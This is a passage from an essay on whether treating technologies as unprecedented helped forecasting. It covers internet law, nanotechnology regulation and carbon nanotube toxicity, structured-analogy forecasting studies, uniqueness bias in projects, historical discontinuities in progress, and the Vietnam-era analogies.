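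In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that required websites to check that visitors were adults if more than a third of the site's content was harmful to minors. Justice Thomas wrote that states had long required shops to check customers' ages, and that smartphones and streaming had given children far easier access to pornography than they had in the 1990s. He applied a less demanding test than the Court had used in *Reno*, reasoning that Texas was regulating minors' access and burdened adults only incidentally. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, writing that the Court had used its strictest test in four similar cases and that Texas should have to show it could not protect children while burdening adults less.

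The majority in *Paxton* compared websites with shops rather than reviving the comparison with broadcasting. The shop comparison had always been available, but as Lessig had explained, it needed a cheap way to check age. It is still imperfect, because a clerk glances at a driver's license and hands it back, whereas a website could keep a record of who visited. Texas forbids that, but visitors have to trust the website to obey.

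Identity checks have spread, as Lessig feared. Freedom House's *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (2025) describes online anonymity as entering a "period of crisis" because free and autocratic countries alike now require identity checks on some platforms. Pornhub, one of the largest pornography sites, stopped serving Texas in 2024 instead of checking ages, and some Texans kept watching by disguising their location. Lessig's alternative has also reappeared, in a law California passed in October 2025. It requires operating systems to tell apps a user's age group, which a parent enters when setting up the device.

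### A policy of restraint and two kinds of tax

On July 1, 1997, five days after *Reno*, the Clinton administration published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. The *Framework* called for private companies to lead and for governments to intervene only where necessary, with simple and predictable rules. One of its five principles was that "governments should recognize the unique qualities of the Internet", which meant that officials should not assume sixty years of telephone and broadcasting law would fit. But the administration also wanted to keep much existing law. It proposed to adapt the commercial code that states already used for sales, and to enforce copyright and ordinary rules against fraud.

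Tax law shows the same mixture. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, another law by Cox and Wyden, barred states and cities for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access. Since many of them taxed telephone service, this was an exemption for a new technology. The act also banned taxes that discriminated against online commerce. This second rule required equal treatment, so officials had to compare an online sale with a similar one in a shop. Like the nuclear liability limit of 1957, the act began as a temporary measure. Congress extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016, when internet access was no longer an infant industry.

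Many online customers avoided sales tax because of a rule from the mail-order business, not because of the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which never exempted online purchases from that tax. In 1967, and again in 1992 in a case about an office supply catalog, the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not make a seller collect its sales tax unless the seller had a physical presence there, such as a shop or warehouse. Customers legally owed the tax themselves, but very few paid it. The same rule applied to online retailers. The "free pass" from taxes that Technology and Society attributed to enthusiasm for the web therefore came partly from treating a website like a catalog.

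The Court abandoned the rule in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), by five votes to four. South Dakota required out-of-state sellers to collect its tax if they sold more than $100,000 of goods or made at least 200 separate sales there in a year. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the rule had been wrong from the start and that online shopping had made it far more costly to the states. The dissenters agreed that the old cases were wrong but thought Congress should make the change. The decision did not affect the ban on taxing internet access.

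### Growth, speech and the harms that older law might have suggested

The people who wanted restraint forecast the internet's growth well. The *Framework* suggested that online commerce might reach tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century. Online retail sales in the United States were about $27 billion in 2000 and about $1.2 trillion in 2024. As Stevens expected, millions of people who would never have owned a printing press now publish whatever they like.

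It is harder to say how much of this the policy caused. Vermeer thinks the early internet might be a best case for governance led by private companies, but also credits the government with paying for the research and buying the first systems. American firms had a huge market with one language and more venture capital than their European competitors. The EU adopted something like the bookstore rule for online services in 2000 and produced fewer large platforms, though it would probably have produced fewer under any liability rule.

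The forecasts about privacy were much worse. The *Framework* relied mainly on companies to regulate themselves, and there were already good reasons to doubt that this would work. Congress had regulated credit bureaus in 1970 because companies that traded in people's records had little incentive to correct or protect them, and the EU had passed a general law on personal data in 1995. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission surveyed some 1,400 websites and found that only 14% told visitors anything about how they used personal information. Lessig predicted the next year that self-regulation would continue to fail because companies gained too much from the data. Congress protected young children's data in 1998 but left adults with only narrower laws, and California passed the first broad state law only in 2018.

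The history of the telephone gave reason to expect that a few platforms would dominate the internet. A telephone network becomes more useful as more people join it, and in the early twentieth century the Bell company used this advantage by refusing to connect smaller rivals. Barlow, however, imagined a world that everyone could enter without regard to economic power. The old competition law still worked, though slowly. In 2024 a federal judge ruled under the Sherman Act of 1890 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. But the comparison with the telephone could also mislead. In November 2025 another judge rejected the government's case against Meta, the owner of Facebook, because TikTok had become a serious competitor. Telephone companies rarely faced such a challenge.

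Television regulation offered a precedent for protecting children from more than obscenity. In 1990 Congress limited advertising time in children's programs, on the theory that young viewers are easy to exploit. Nobody set a similar limit for websites in 1996, when legislators who worried about children online were thinking mostly about pornography. They could not have foreseen feeds that choose each video to keep a particular child watching, but they knew that a business paid by advertisers has a reason to hold children's attention.

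Comparisons with older media also produced bad decisions. The comparison with broadcasting led Congress to write an indecency law that would have silenced health educators, and the comparison with newspapers led a court to penalize Prodigy for moderating its service. One premise of *Reno*, that users had to look for most of what they saw online, has weakened since 1997 because recommendation feeds now show people things they never asked for, as radio does. The distinction based on scarcity still holds, because broadcast frequencies are limited in a way that web pages are not.

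Section 230 has proved hard to reverse. Vermeer connects the internet's history with the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easy to change while it is young and its effects are unknown, but hard to change once they are clear. Congress gave Section 230 no expiry date and required no review, and some of the world's largest companies have since built their businesses around it. In 1957 Congress had required reactor owners to buy insurance in return for a limit on their liability. It required nothing comparable of online services, so people in Zeran's position had no fund to claim from.

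## Nanotechnology and the deliberate use of comparisons

Scholars and officials deliberately looked for precedents for nanotechnology early, while there were still few products to regulate. Congress, by contrast, had borrowed its 1996 rule on online indecency from broadcasting without much study of whether the internet resembled radio. The precedents proposed for nanotechnology included asbestos, genetically modified crops, recombinant DNA, nuclear fallout and cold fusion, and enough years have passed to check how well most of these comparisons fit.

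### Why size changes a substance

A nanometer is a billionth of a meter, and a human hair is roughly 80,000 nanometers wide. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000), in which the White House argued for a new research program, defined nanotechnology as work with structures of about 1 to 100 nanometers that have new properties because of their size.

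Substances change at this scale partly because more of their atoms are on the surface, where chemical reactions take place. A solid cube one centimeter wide has a surface area of six square centimeters. Cut into cubes ten nanometers wide, the same material would have a surface area of 600 square meters, more than two tennis courts. Gold hardly reacts in a ring but can speed up reactions as a powder this fine. Very small grains also scatter less visible light. Titanium dioxide, the white pigment in paint, becomes transparent when its grains are small enough, so sunscreens can contain it without leaving a white film on the skin.

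The National Science and Technology Council added that behavior at the nanoscale is "not necessarily predictable" from larger pieces of the same material. This claim helped justify spending on research. It also implied that a company selling a finer form of an ordinary substance could not simply rely on the ordinary form's safety record.

### Promises and gray goo

In January 2000 President Clinton asked Congress for $495 million for nanotechnology research, 83% more than the year before. The Council promised "the next industrial revolution" in the subtitle of its report, and suggested in the text that the effects might be at least as significant as those of microelectronics, medical imaging, computer-aided engineering and plastics combined. It made no claim about governance. It wanted existing agencies to spend the money and proposed no new regulator. It set aside about 6% of the budget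 for workforce training and research on ethical, legal and social effects.

The government has since spent more than $40 billion, and some of the forecasts were good. The Council expected nanotechnology to change how people made almost everything, "from vaccines to computers". In 2020 the first RNA vaccines for Covid-19 used fatty particles about 100 nanometers wide to carry the RNA into patients' cells. Clinton imagined fitting the Library of Congress into a device the size of a sugar cube. A stack of today's memory cards that size could hold the plain text of most of its books, though not its films and recordings. But cars are not made from a material ten times as strong as steel, and nanotechnology has mostly improved existing industries rather than started a revolution.

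The fears were about a different kind of nanotechnology. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that could assemble almost anything from atoms, including copies of themselves. If they escaped control, they might turn the living world into what people came to call gray goo. In *Narratives for Nanotech*, the anthropologist Toumey (2005) describes how such fears spread through novels, films and comments by Prince Charles, while the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organization, called for a moratorium on commercial development. US officials distanced themselves from Drexler's machines, and this protected their budget from ridicule. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that the machines could not work. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* pointed out that they did not exist, and nobody has built one since. It said the nanotechnology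 that did exist raised only "a fairly narrow set of familiar concerns", mainly whether the particles were safe.

### Looking for a precedent

At a House hearing in April 2003, the chemist Vicki Colvin warned that nanotechnology could go from "wow" to "yuck" to bankruptcy, as she thought genetically modified crops had. Representative David Wu brought up the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the open air. *Regulating Nanotechnology Via Analogy, Pt. 2* (McCray, 2013) explains that people's choice of precedent depended on how they defined nanotechnology. Those who saw it as a new kind of material thought of asbestos, those who saw a set of laboratory techniques thought of recombinant DNA and its research guidelines, and those who feared an invisible global threat thought of fallout and a ban. People who seemed to disagree about history were often talking about different things. It was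 therefore hard to say whether nanotechnology as a whole had a precedent, but much easier to ask the question about one material.

Toumey wanted to predict how the public would react to nanotechnology. He began by writing down general rules about new technologies and found that each had an equally true opposite. For example, new devices are at first so expensive that they widen class differences, but mass production soon makes them cheap. He called such rules "platitudes" and turned to two cases that, like nanotechnology, had attracted extravagant promises.

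Toumey compared nanotechnology with cold fusion and recombinant DNA. In 1989 two chemists announced in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a tabletop cell, and enthusiasts predicted almost unlimited cheap energy. Other scientists soon discredited the result, but the public never turned against the idea, because everyone expected to benefit about equally. Recombinant DNA seemed to give a few experts great power over everybody else. Toumey concluded that nanotechnology would provoke a reaction at least as ugly as the one to recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts, if exaggerated promises frightened people, a few people controlled profound changes, and scientists showed contempt for public safety. He thought the first two conditions were already present in 2005 and the third was still undecided.

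Toumey argues that extravagant promises about recombinant DNA provoked extravagant fears, but the promises he quotes date from 1977, three years after scientists had raised the alarm themselves. He also blames public fears for the end of Paul Berg's tumor virus experiment, although Berg dropped it because colleagues objected. Still, his forecast has held up reasonably well. Two of the towns that had made rules for recombinant DNA also took up nanotechnology. Berkeley began requiring companies to report their nanoparticles in 2006, and a Cambridge committee decided in 2008 that the city needed no ordinance. Neither debate was nearly as bitter as the one in 1976. This fits Toumey's account, since no major scandal about concealed dangers had occurred, but his forecast has three conditions, which also makes it hard to prove wrong.

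### Five lessons from earlier regulation

In *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?* (2009), the law professors Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott drew on a wider range of cases. They advised governments to earn public trust, to avoid regulating a new technology more heavily than older ones that pose the same risks, to write rules that can adapt, to take moral objections seriously, and to coordinate with other countries before national rules become difficult to change.

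They based the advice about trust on accidents such as Three Mile Island and on the British government's false assurances about mad cow disease. To keep rules adaptable, they suggested expiry dates or compulsory reviews. On moral objections, they noted that thousands of people had written to the Food and Drug Administration about cloned animals, and the agency had replied that ethics was outside its mandate. They proposed giving each agency an ethics committee that could advise but not decide.

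Marchant and colleagues admit that their first two lessons conflict, because a worried public may want special rules that the evidence does not justify. Their example is Magic Nano, a bathroom cleaner that went on sale in Germany in 2006. Within days, dozens of people complained of breathing problems and several went to the hospital. Campaigners called for a worldwide moratorium on nanotechnology. The German government then announced that the product contained no nanotechnology, and interest in the injuries faded. Marchant and colleagues see a double standard, and they are probably right about the first headlines. But the cleaner had already come off the market before the announcement, which also gave people less reason to worry.

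### How each government treated familiar substances

US agencies mostly relied on laws they already had. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used a 1976 law on toxic chemicals, which requires companies to notify the agency before making a new chemical but requires much less for chemicals already on the agency's list. The EPA therefore had to decide whether a nanoscale form of a listed chemical counted as new. In January 2008 it decided that a substance with the same molecular identity as a listed one was not new, however small its particles were. *The novelty of nano and the regulatory challenge of newness* argues that this policy failed to deal adequately with what was new about nanomaterials. In 2017 the EPA began requiring manufacturers to file a one-time report on nanoscale forms with distinctive properties, including any safety data they had.

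The results of using existing law depended heavily on which law applied. In 1999 the FDA decided that very fine titanium dioxide in sunscreen was just a grade of an ingredient it had already reviewed. But when a company packed the old cancer drug paclitaxel into particles about 130 nanometers wide, it had to file a new drug application and present clinical evidence, because drug law requires a review of each new formulation. The FDA approved the drug, Abraxane, in 2005. The requirement for evidence did not depend on whether the particles counted as nanotechnology, and they were too large to meet the usual definition.

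The European Union kept its general laws on chemicals and cosmetics but added definitions and special duties for nanomaterials. Since 2013, labels on cosmetics sold there have had to include "(nano)" after the name of any nanoscale ingredient. In 2011 the European Commission recommended a general definition under which a material counts as a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometers in any dimension. Because the threshold is based on the number of particles rather than their weight, a powder can qualify even if nanoscale grains make up very little of its weight. For example, if half the grains are 50 nanometers wide and the other half are 1,000, each large grain weighs 8,000 times as much as a small one, so the small grains make up only about a hundredth of one percent of the powder's weight.

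| Material | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A listed industrial chemical in nano form | Not a new chemical; a one-time report since 2017 in some cases | Specific safety information on nano forms since 2020, above one metric ton a year |
| Titanium dioxide in sunscreen | Same ingredient as the ordinary pigment | Separate approval, a "(nano)" label, and no use in products that people might inhale |
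| Carbon nanotubes | Generally new chemicals, which the EPA reviews before manufacture | Specific safety information, as for other nano forms |

Marchant and colleagues feared that special rules for nanotechnology would repeat the European treatment of modified crops. The two cases are only partly alike, because European crop law depends on how breeders made a plant, whereas particle size is a property of the product itself and can affect where the particles end up in the body. McCray reports a better objection from the risk specialist Andrew Maynard, who argued that a single definition would be a hindrance and that regulators should look for the points at which a particular material becomes dangerous. A particle of 101 nanometers is no safer than one of 99. The Commission had promised to review its definition by the end of 2014 but did not revise it until 2022, so even a scheduled review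 does not guarantee that rules stay current.

### Carbon nanotubes and asbestos

A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon atoms rolled into a cylinder. It chemically resembles graphite, the material in pencils, and early safety sheets for nanotubes often gave the exposure limit for graphite dust. Some nanotubes are shaped like asbestos fibers. In 1998, before there was a large nanotube industry, *Science* published an article called "Nanotubes: The Next Asbestos?"

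The comparison with asbestos was based on a causal theory. *A Review of the Carcinogenic Potential of Thick Rigid and Thin Flexible* (Ahmed, Naiki-Ito and colleagues, 2025) traces it to experiments by Mearl Stanton, who tested 72 fibrous materials and argued that durable fibers cause cancer because of their dimensions, whatever they are made of. Immune cells called macrophages normally swallow particles and carry them away, but they cannot fully enclose a fiber longer than about 15 micrometers (15,000 nanometers). The fiber stays in place, and the cells keep releasing substances that inflame the surrounding tissue. After decades this can lead to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen.

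In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues tested whether nanotubes followed the same rule. They injected 50 micrograms of material into the abdomens of mice, where the lining resembles that of the chest, and examined the mice after one day and seven days (Jaurand, Renier and Daubriac 2009, *Mesothelioma*). They tested several kinds of nanotube, short and long asbestos, and carbon black, a soot-like powder without fibers.

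| Material | Length | Inflammation and granulomas |
|---|---|---|
| Short nanotubes | 1 to 5 micrometers | No |
| Tangled nanotubes | 5 to 20 micrometers | No |
| Long nanotubes, first sample | 24% over 15 micrometers | Yes |
| Long nanotubes, second sample | 84% over 15 micrometers | Yes |
| Short asbestos | 4.5% over 15 micrometers | No |
| Long asbestos | 50.4% over 15 micrometers | Yes |
| Carbon black | No fibers | No |

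Granulomas are clumps of immune cells that form around something the body cannot remove. The carbon black showed that carbon alone was not responsible, and the two asbestos samples showed that the test could distinguish a dangerous fiber from a less dangerous one. The test of the analogy was well designed, but a week is too short for cancer to develop, and workers inhale nanotubes rather than being injected with them.

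The same year, Atsuya Takagi and colleagues tested whether nanotubes could cause cancer by injecting MWCNT-7, a long, stiff Japanese nanotube, into mice bred to develop tumors easily. Mesothelioma appeared in 14 of 16 mice, compared with 14 of 18 given asbestos. Critics objected to the dose, which was 60 times Poland's. Takagi's team repeated the experiment in 2012 with much lower doses, and 5 of 20 mice given just 3 micrograms still developed mesothelioma.

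In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified MWCNT-7, a type of carbon nanotube, as "possibly carcinogenic to humans" and said it could not classify other carbon nanotubes. It relied partly on an experiment in which mice inhaled MWCNT-7 after receiving a chemical that causes cancer. Lung tumors developed in 90% of these mice, compared with 52% of mice that received only the chemical. Inhaling the nanotubes without receiving the chemical made little difference to tumor rates. The classification concerns hazard, meaning whether something can cause cancer at all, and does not estimate how likely that is at the levels workers breathe.

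The comparison with asbestos depends partly on how durable the nanotubes are. *Durability and inflammogenic impact of carbon nanotubes compared with asbestos fibres* reports that one sample of long nanotubes became much shorter after ten weeks in a fluid that imitates conditions in the lung, and then caused little inflammation. A more worrying exception to the comparison comes from two-year experiments on rats. In one, described by Ahmed and colleagues, Saleh and colleagues put thin, tangled nanotubes into the lungs. As the fiber rule predicts, none of the rats developed mesothelioma, but 7 of 20 at the higher dose developed lung tumors, compared with 1 of 19 untreated rats. Anyone relying on the asbestos comparison alone would have thought the tangled tubes fairly safe, and workers mostly encounter nanotubes in clumps.

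Carbon black would have been a helpful older precedent here. It was harmless in Poland's experiment, but it causes lung tumors in rats that inhale a lot of it, and the cancer agency classified it as possibly carcinogenic in 1996. Toxicologists disagree about how well these tumors predict the risk to people, because rats' lungs react strongly to heavy loads of many dusts.

No one yet knows whether nanotubes have caused cancer in any worker. Mesothelioma usually takes decades to appear, and the industry is young and small. It made about 14,400 tons of nanotubes in 2022, while asbestos production peaked at nearly five million tons a year.

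### Which comparisons helped

The asbestos comparison was the most useful because it concerned a particular material and came with a mechanism that scientists could test. It also changed how people handled nanotubes. In 2013 the US agency for research on workplace safety recommended an exposure limit for them 5,000 times stricter than the legal limit for synthetic graphite dust, although employers do not have to follow the recommendation. In 1991 a court had thrown out most of the EPA's ban on asbestos because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome rule, as the 1976 chemicals law required. McCray concludes that if the EPA could not ban asbestos under that law, it had little chance of banning a nanotube that resembled it. Congress removed the requirement in 2016.

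The comparison with genetically modified crops was less accurate. Colvin's warning may have encouraged officials to fund safety research, but nanotechnology did not face a backlash on the scale of the one against modified crops. McCray notes that genetic engineering had critics from the start and that many nanomaterials have nothing to do with living things. Food was a partial exception, as the EU banned the food coloring titanium dioxide, which contains some nanoparticles, in 2022 after its food safety agency could not rule out damage to DNA. The comparison with fallout was the weakest. Nanoparticles are invisible and can spread widely, but fallout is dangerous because it is radioactive.

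The record gives only weak support to the idea that the promise of an industrial revolution later made regulators ask for more evidence of safety. American officials made some of the grandest promises, yet American agencies added fewer special requirements than Europe did. European legislators also had specific scientific advice. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering had recommended treating chemicals in nano form as new substances and listing them on labels, because small particles can be more toxic than large ones. Promises can also discourage regulation, since officials who expect a technology to make the economy safer and more sustainable may hesitate to slow it down. *Too Enabling to Fail* (Surber, 2025) studies the tension between safety and innovation in a field that raised those expectations.

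The promoters' claim about mechanism was a better reason to ask for evidence than their claim about size. If a nanomaterial's properties are hard to predict from the ordinary substance, its toxicity may be too. The EPA could have drawn that conclusion in 2008 from what the White House had written in 2000, but it chose to classify nanomaterials by their molecular identity.

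## Whether refusing comparisons improved prediction

People who refused to compare a new technology with anything older made few of the best forecasts about it and several of the worst. The table gives one good and one bad forecast for each of the six cases. Choosing them takes some judgment, because people made many predictions and some can't be scored. Marchant and Sylvester's *Transnational Models for Regulation of Nanotechnology* cites a forecast that spending on nanotechnology would grow from $13 billion to more than $1 trillion by 2015. Whether that came true depends on whether the full price of a car with one nanoscale coating counts as spending on nanotechnology.

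| Case | Kind of claim | Who made it | Decision | Good forecast | Bad forecast | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Size, mechanism, governance | Stimson, Truman | State monopoly, secrecy, plan for an international authority | Soviet bomb in January 1950 at the earliest (CIA analysts) | Soviet bomb in 1960 to 1965 (Groves) | Mixed: private reactors after eight years, secrecy rule still in force |
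| Civil nuclear power | Size | Insurers, reactor builders | Limit on liability | A stuck valve could lead to an uncovered core (Dunn) | Safety problems solved by 1967 (congressional committee) | Hard: a ten-year law now runs to 2065 |
| Recombinant DNA | Mechanism | Molecular biologists | Moratorium, then strict laboratory rules | One foreign gene would not make K-12 dangerous (Falmouth meeting) | An irreversible attack on the biosphere (Chargaff) | Easy: relaxed from 1978 |
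| Modified crops | Mechanism | European legislators; US officials denied it | Separate law in Europe, existing laws in the United States | Weeds could overcome glyphosate (Gressel) | They were unlikely to (Monsanto's scientists) | Hard: Europe's first exemptions for edited plants start in 2028 |
| Internet | Governance | Barlow, Johnson and Post, in part the Clinton administration | Section 230, few new rules | Governments could control content through local companies (Goldsmith) | Controls at the border would fail (Johnson and Post) | Hard: no expiry date, few exceptions |
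| Nanotechnology | Size, mechanism | White House science council | Research money, mostly existing laws | Long, stiff nanotubes might act like asbestos (toxicologists) | The next industrial revolution (White House) | Fairly easy in law, slow in practice |

### Where refusal helped and where it hurt

Nearly all the good forecasts came from comparisons. The CIA's analysts used the American bomb project, Dunn used a near-accident at another reactor, and the specialists at Falmouth used known diseases of the gut. But comparisons also produced bad forecasts. Groves judged Soviet industry by his own experience of large construction projects, and Monsanto's scientists judged glyphosate's future by its first twenty years. When many people each choose a different precedent, one of them will probably be right, and that person is easy to identify afterward. The table therefore can't show that an official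 at the time could have picked the right comparison.

Hardly anyone forecast well without making comparisons. The 1957 reactor study came closest, because it calculated the effects of an accident from physics. But it could not estimate how often accidents would happen, which a record of similar cases would have shown.

Refusing a particular comparison sometimes helped. Toxicologists were right to doubt that carbon nanotubes were as safe as graphite, and the Supreme Court had good reasons in 1997 to reject the comparison between the internet and broadcasting. Both the toxicologists and the Court gave specific reasons why the old comparison did not fit, and replaced it with another.

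Refusing comparisons harmed prediction most when the useful precedent came from a different field. Officials who relied on websites to regulate their own use of personal data could have taken the history of credit bureaus as a warning. Planners of atomic control could have looked at what had happened to the plans for aviation. In recombinant DNA research, the emphasis on novelty caused a fairly short delay to work that turned out to be safe.

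For several decisions, the outcome doesn't show whether refusing comparisons improved prediction. Strict rules may be part of the reason the first recombinant DNA experiments did no harm. Nobody knows whether companies would have built reactors without a limit on liability, or whether Stalin would have accepted a smaller bargain. Nanotubes may yet turn out to have harmed workers.

### Three patterns and the cases that fit them worst

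People may reject an analogy and then keep using it, or a similar one, without saying so. Lilienthal's consultants called the bomb beyond human experience but inherited the design of the aviation plans. Johnson and Post denied that cyberspace had clear parallels but modeled its self-government on clubs and churches. The same may happen in foreign policy. *The Role of Analogical Reasoning in Novel Foreign-Policy Situations* (2009) examines how President Jimmy Carter's administration handled the Iranian hostage crisis, which its members saw as largely unprecedented, and proposes that analogies may play a crucial part even in such situations.

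European crop law fits this pattern least well. Legislators set aside the comparison with ordinary breeding in 1990 and openly brought it back in 2026, by writing into the law a test of what conventional breeders could have produced. This makes the comparison much easier to criticize than one that officials use without noticing.

A second possible pattern is that people stretch a true claim about size into a claim about governance. Lilienthal later admitted to something like this. Nanotechnology fits badly, because the White House promised an industrial revolution but proposed no new regulator. Recombinant DNA and modified crops hardly fit either, because the argument for new rules started from how they worked. Only the bomb is a clear example, so this looks more like a mistake to watch for than a general tendency. The step from size to governance can also be legitimate if there is additional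 evidence for it. The insurers of 1957 gave that kind of evidence when they explained how much cover the market could provide and why reactor owners wanted more.

Temporary exceptions also tend to become permanent. Congress meant the nuclear liability limit to last ten years and the ban on internet access taxes to last three, and both are still in force. But with recombinant DNA, scientists ended their moratorium after about seven months, and the NIH began to relax its rules after two and a half years.

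The difference seems to depend on who wants the rule to end and whom they have to persuade. Molecular biologists wanted fewer restrictions, and the NIH could loosen them without asking Congress. The nuclear industry wanted to keep its limit on liability, and the people who might lose by it cannot lobby because they don't know they will be the victims of a future accident. This explanation doesn't cover everything. Many physicists disliked the atomic secrecy rule, but they had to persuade a government that valued it.

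### Experts who had to list their comparisons

Six cases that became famous cannot show how well comparison works in general. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) tested comparison on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. The researchers disguised the conflicts, described each in two pages or less, and emailed the descriptions to experts, each with a list of three to six possible outcomes.

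Some experts chose the outcome they expected. Others followed a procedure that Green and Armstrong call structured analogies. They listed as many similar cases as they could, noted similarities and differences, rated each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and said which of the possible outcomes best matched how each case had ended. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome of the case each expert had rated most similar as the forecast.

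| Basis of the forecast | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Unaided judgment | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all forecasts | 46% |
| Experts who listed one analogy | 38% |
| Experts who listed two or more | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

The structured forecasts did better in seven of the eight conflicts. Neither years of experience in managing conflicts nor discussion with colleagues helped. The result most relevant to novelty claims comes from 22 forecasts in which experts listed analogies but predicted a different outcome, in effect deciding that this case was different. These forecasts were right 25% of the time, while the outcomes of the experts' own analogies would have been right 45% of the time.

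The sample is small, though, and Green and Armstrong did not assign the experts to the two methods at random. The structured task took longer and drew fewer replies, so the people who finished it may have been more diligent. Experts who could think of several analogies may also have been better forecasters for other reasons. Even with the structured method, most forecasts were wrong, and for the takeover only 8% were right, well below chance.

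### Managers who thought their project was unique

Project managers often say that their project is unlike any other. In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) tested whether managers who say this do worse. They contacted 365 organizations, and 34 shared usable records. They then asked the leaders of 219 completed IT projects to rate, from one to ten, how strongly they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others.

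They had cost figures for 167 of these projects. Each extra point on the scale was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher, a difference of 45 points between the bottom and top of the scale. They put the risk of an extreme overrun (76% or more) at 1% for the projects that seemed least unusual and 37% for those that seemed most unusual. (The coefficients they report imply about 30% instead of 37%, which is still far higher than 1%.) They found no clear link between a project's score and its delays or benefits, but they had much less data on these.

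Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked managers how unique their projects were only after the projects had ended, when a manager whose budget had doubled had a good reason to say that nothing could have prepared anyone for it. *Uniqueness Bias* concedes that the statistics cannot rule out this explanation, but argues from other research that the belief comes first. *The Uniqueness Trap*, the version for managers by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, is less careful and calls the bias the cause of the overruns. Managers also tended to rate projects as unique when they were complex and full of unknowns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that these features did not explain extreme overruns once they had allowed for the rating, but the rating may reflect difficulties that managers noticed and the questionnaire did not measure.

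They also checked whether the managers were right by searching 6,219 other projects for ones similar to the 59 with a score of seven or more. For all 59 they found an earlier or simultaneous project of the same kind in the same organization or industry. One manager had given the top score to a standard warehouse program that his company already ran at nearly 1,000 other sites, because nobody had yet used it in the Czech Republic. This is good evidence that people mistake what is new to them for something new to everyone, but weaker evidence that nothing is ever unique, because a test that accepts any project of similar scope will find a precedent for nearly everything.

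Bent Flyvbjerg made the same mistake himself. Around 2004, a Swedish official asked him what it would cost to dismantle the country's nuclear power stations and store the waste. Flyvbjerg said he could not help, because no country had carried out such a program. But the official had noticed that consultants put the risk of cost overruns below the figure Flyvbjerg had found for ordinary roads, bridges and railways. The official reasoned that dismantling reactors was unlikely to be more predictable than those projects, since it would take far longer and hardly anyone had tried it. He proposed treating the transport figure as a minimum. The nuclear industry would start paying into a fund on that basis, and the government would adjust the payments as it learned more. Sweden adopted the plan.

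### How often progress jumps

Claims about size are sometimes true, and researchers can estimate how often. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in 38 historical trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how the group extended each past trend forward, then measured how many years of ordinary progress a new invention had delivered at once.

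The researchers found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress in at least one trend, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nonstop transatlantic flight, and the atomic bomb. About a third of the trends contained such a jump, but this overstates how common jumps are, because the researchers had picked many of the trends suspecting they would find one. On average, a trend had roughly one large jump per thousand years. Some celebrated inventions produced no clear jump. Syphilis deaths in the United States were already falling fast before penicillin came into wide use, and the capacity of cables under the Atlantic grew smoothly.

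The atomic bomb shows how large such a jump can be. For about a thousand years, the best explosives had ranged from half to twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight. An early atomic bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, that was worth about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. There is no sign that atomic explosions were also cheaper. In 2014 dollars, making one more bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, while a ton of TNT had cost about $10,500 in 1920. The comparison is rough because the price of TNT leaves out the casing and the rest of a finished bomb.

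A reader commenting on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects that people found the cost figure by looking for a measure that would make the jump disappear. The objection is fair if the question is whether the bomb changed war, since a single aircraft could now destroy a city. But a treasury official planning a budget would still have needed the cost. Truman's claim about size was correct by one measure and doubtful by another, so anyone making such a claim should name the measure.

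Comparison can help predict even a sudden jump in progress. In the 1950s, rockets were gaining speed faster than aircraft, and a missile has to fly extremely fast to cross an ocean. Grace points out that somebody watching both trends could have foreseen that the first intercontinental missile would break the speed record by a wide margin. She also noticed that in 14 of the 15 trends where the rate of progress changed sharply, at least one such change came with a jump. She made this observation quickly and thought it needed checking, but if it holds, a jump is also a reason to distrust the old trend afterward.

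### Korea, Munich and Vietnam

The best-known evidence against analogies comes from the American decision to fight in Vietnam. *Analogies at War* (Khong 1992) examines how officials reasoned in 1965, when President Lyndon Johnson began sustained bombing of North Vietnam and sent combat troops to the South. They often recalled the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia, and concluded that giving way would bring a bigger war. They also compared South Vietnam with South Korea, which American troops had saved from a communist invasion in 1950.

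In Khong's account, the Korean comparison influenced how Johnson fought as well as whether he did. Officials expected intervention to succeed, but they feared going too far because China had entered the Korean War when American forces advanced toward its border. This helps explain why Johnson escalated step by step when his military chiefs wanted heavier bombing from the start. Skeptics answer that leaders use analogies mainly to justify what they have already decided. Khong argues that leaders also use them to define a problem, judge the stakes and estimate whether an option will work. The two explanations are hard to separate, because gradual escalation also suited Johnson, who did not want a big war to endanger his domestic program.

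In October 1964 George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, rejected the comparison in a long memorandum on why South Vietnam was not Korea. In Korea, the United States had fought under a United Nations mandate, in support of a fairly stable government, against an army that had openly crossed a border. None of this was true of Vietnam. Ball preferred a comparison with the French, who had lost their own war in Vietnam after their defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. In June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, explained in a memorandum why the French case was not a good guide.

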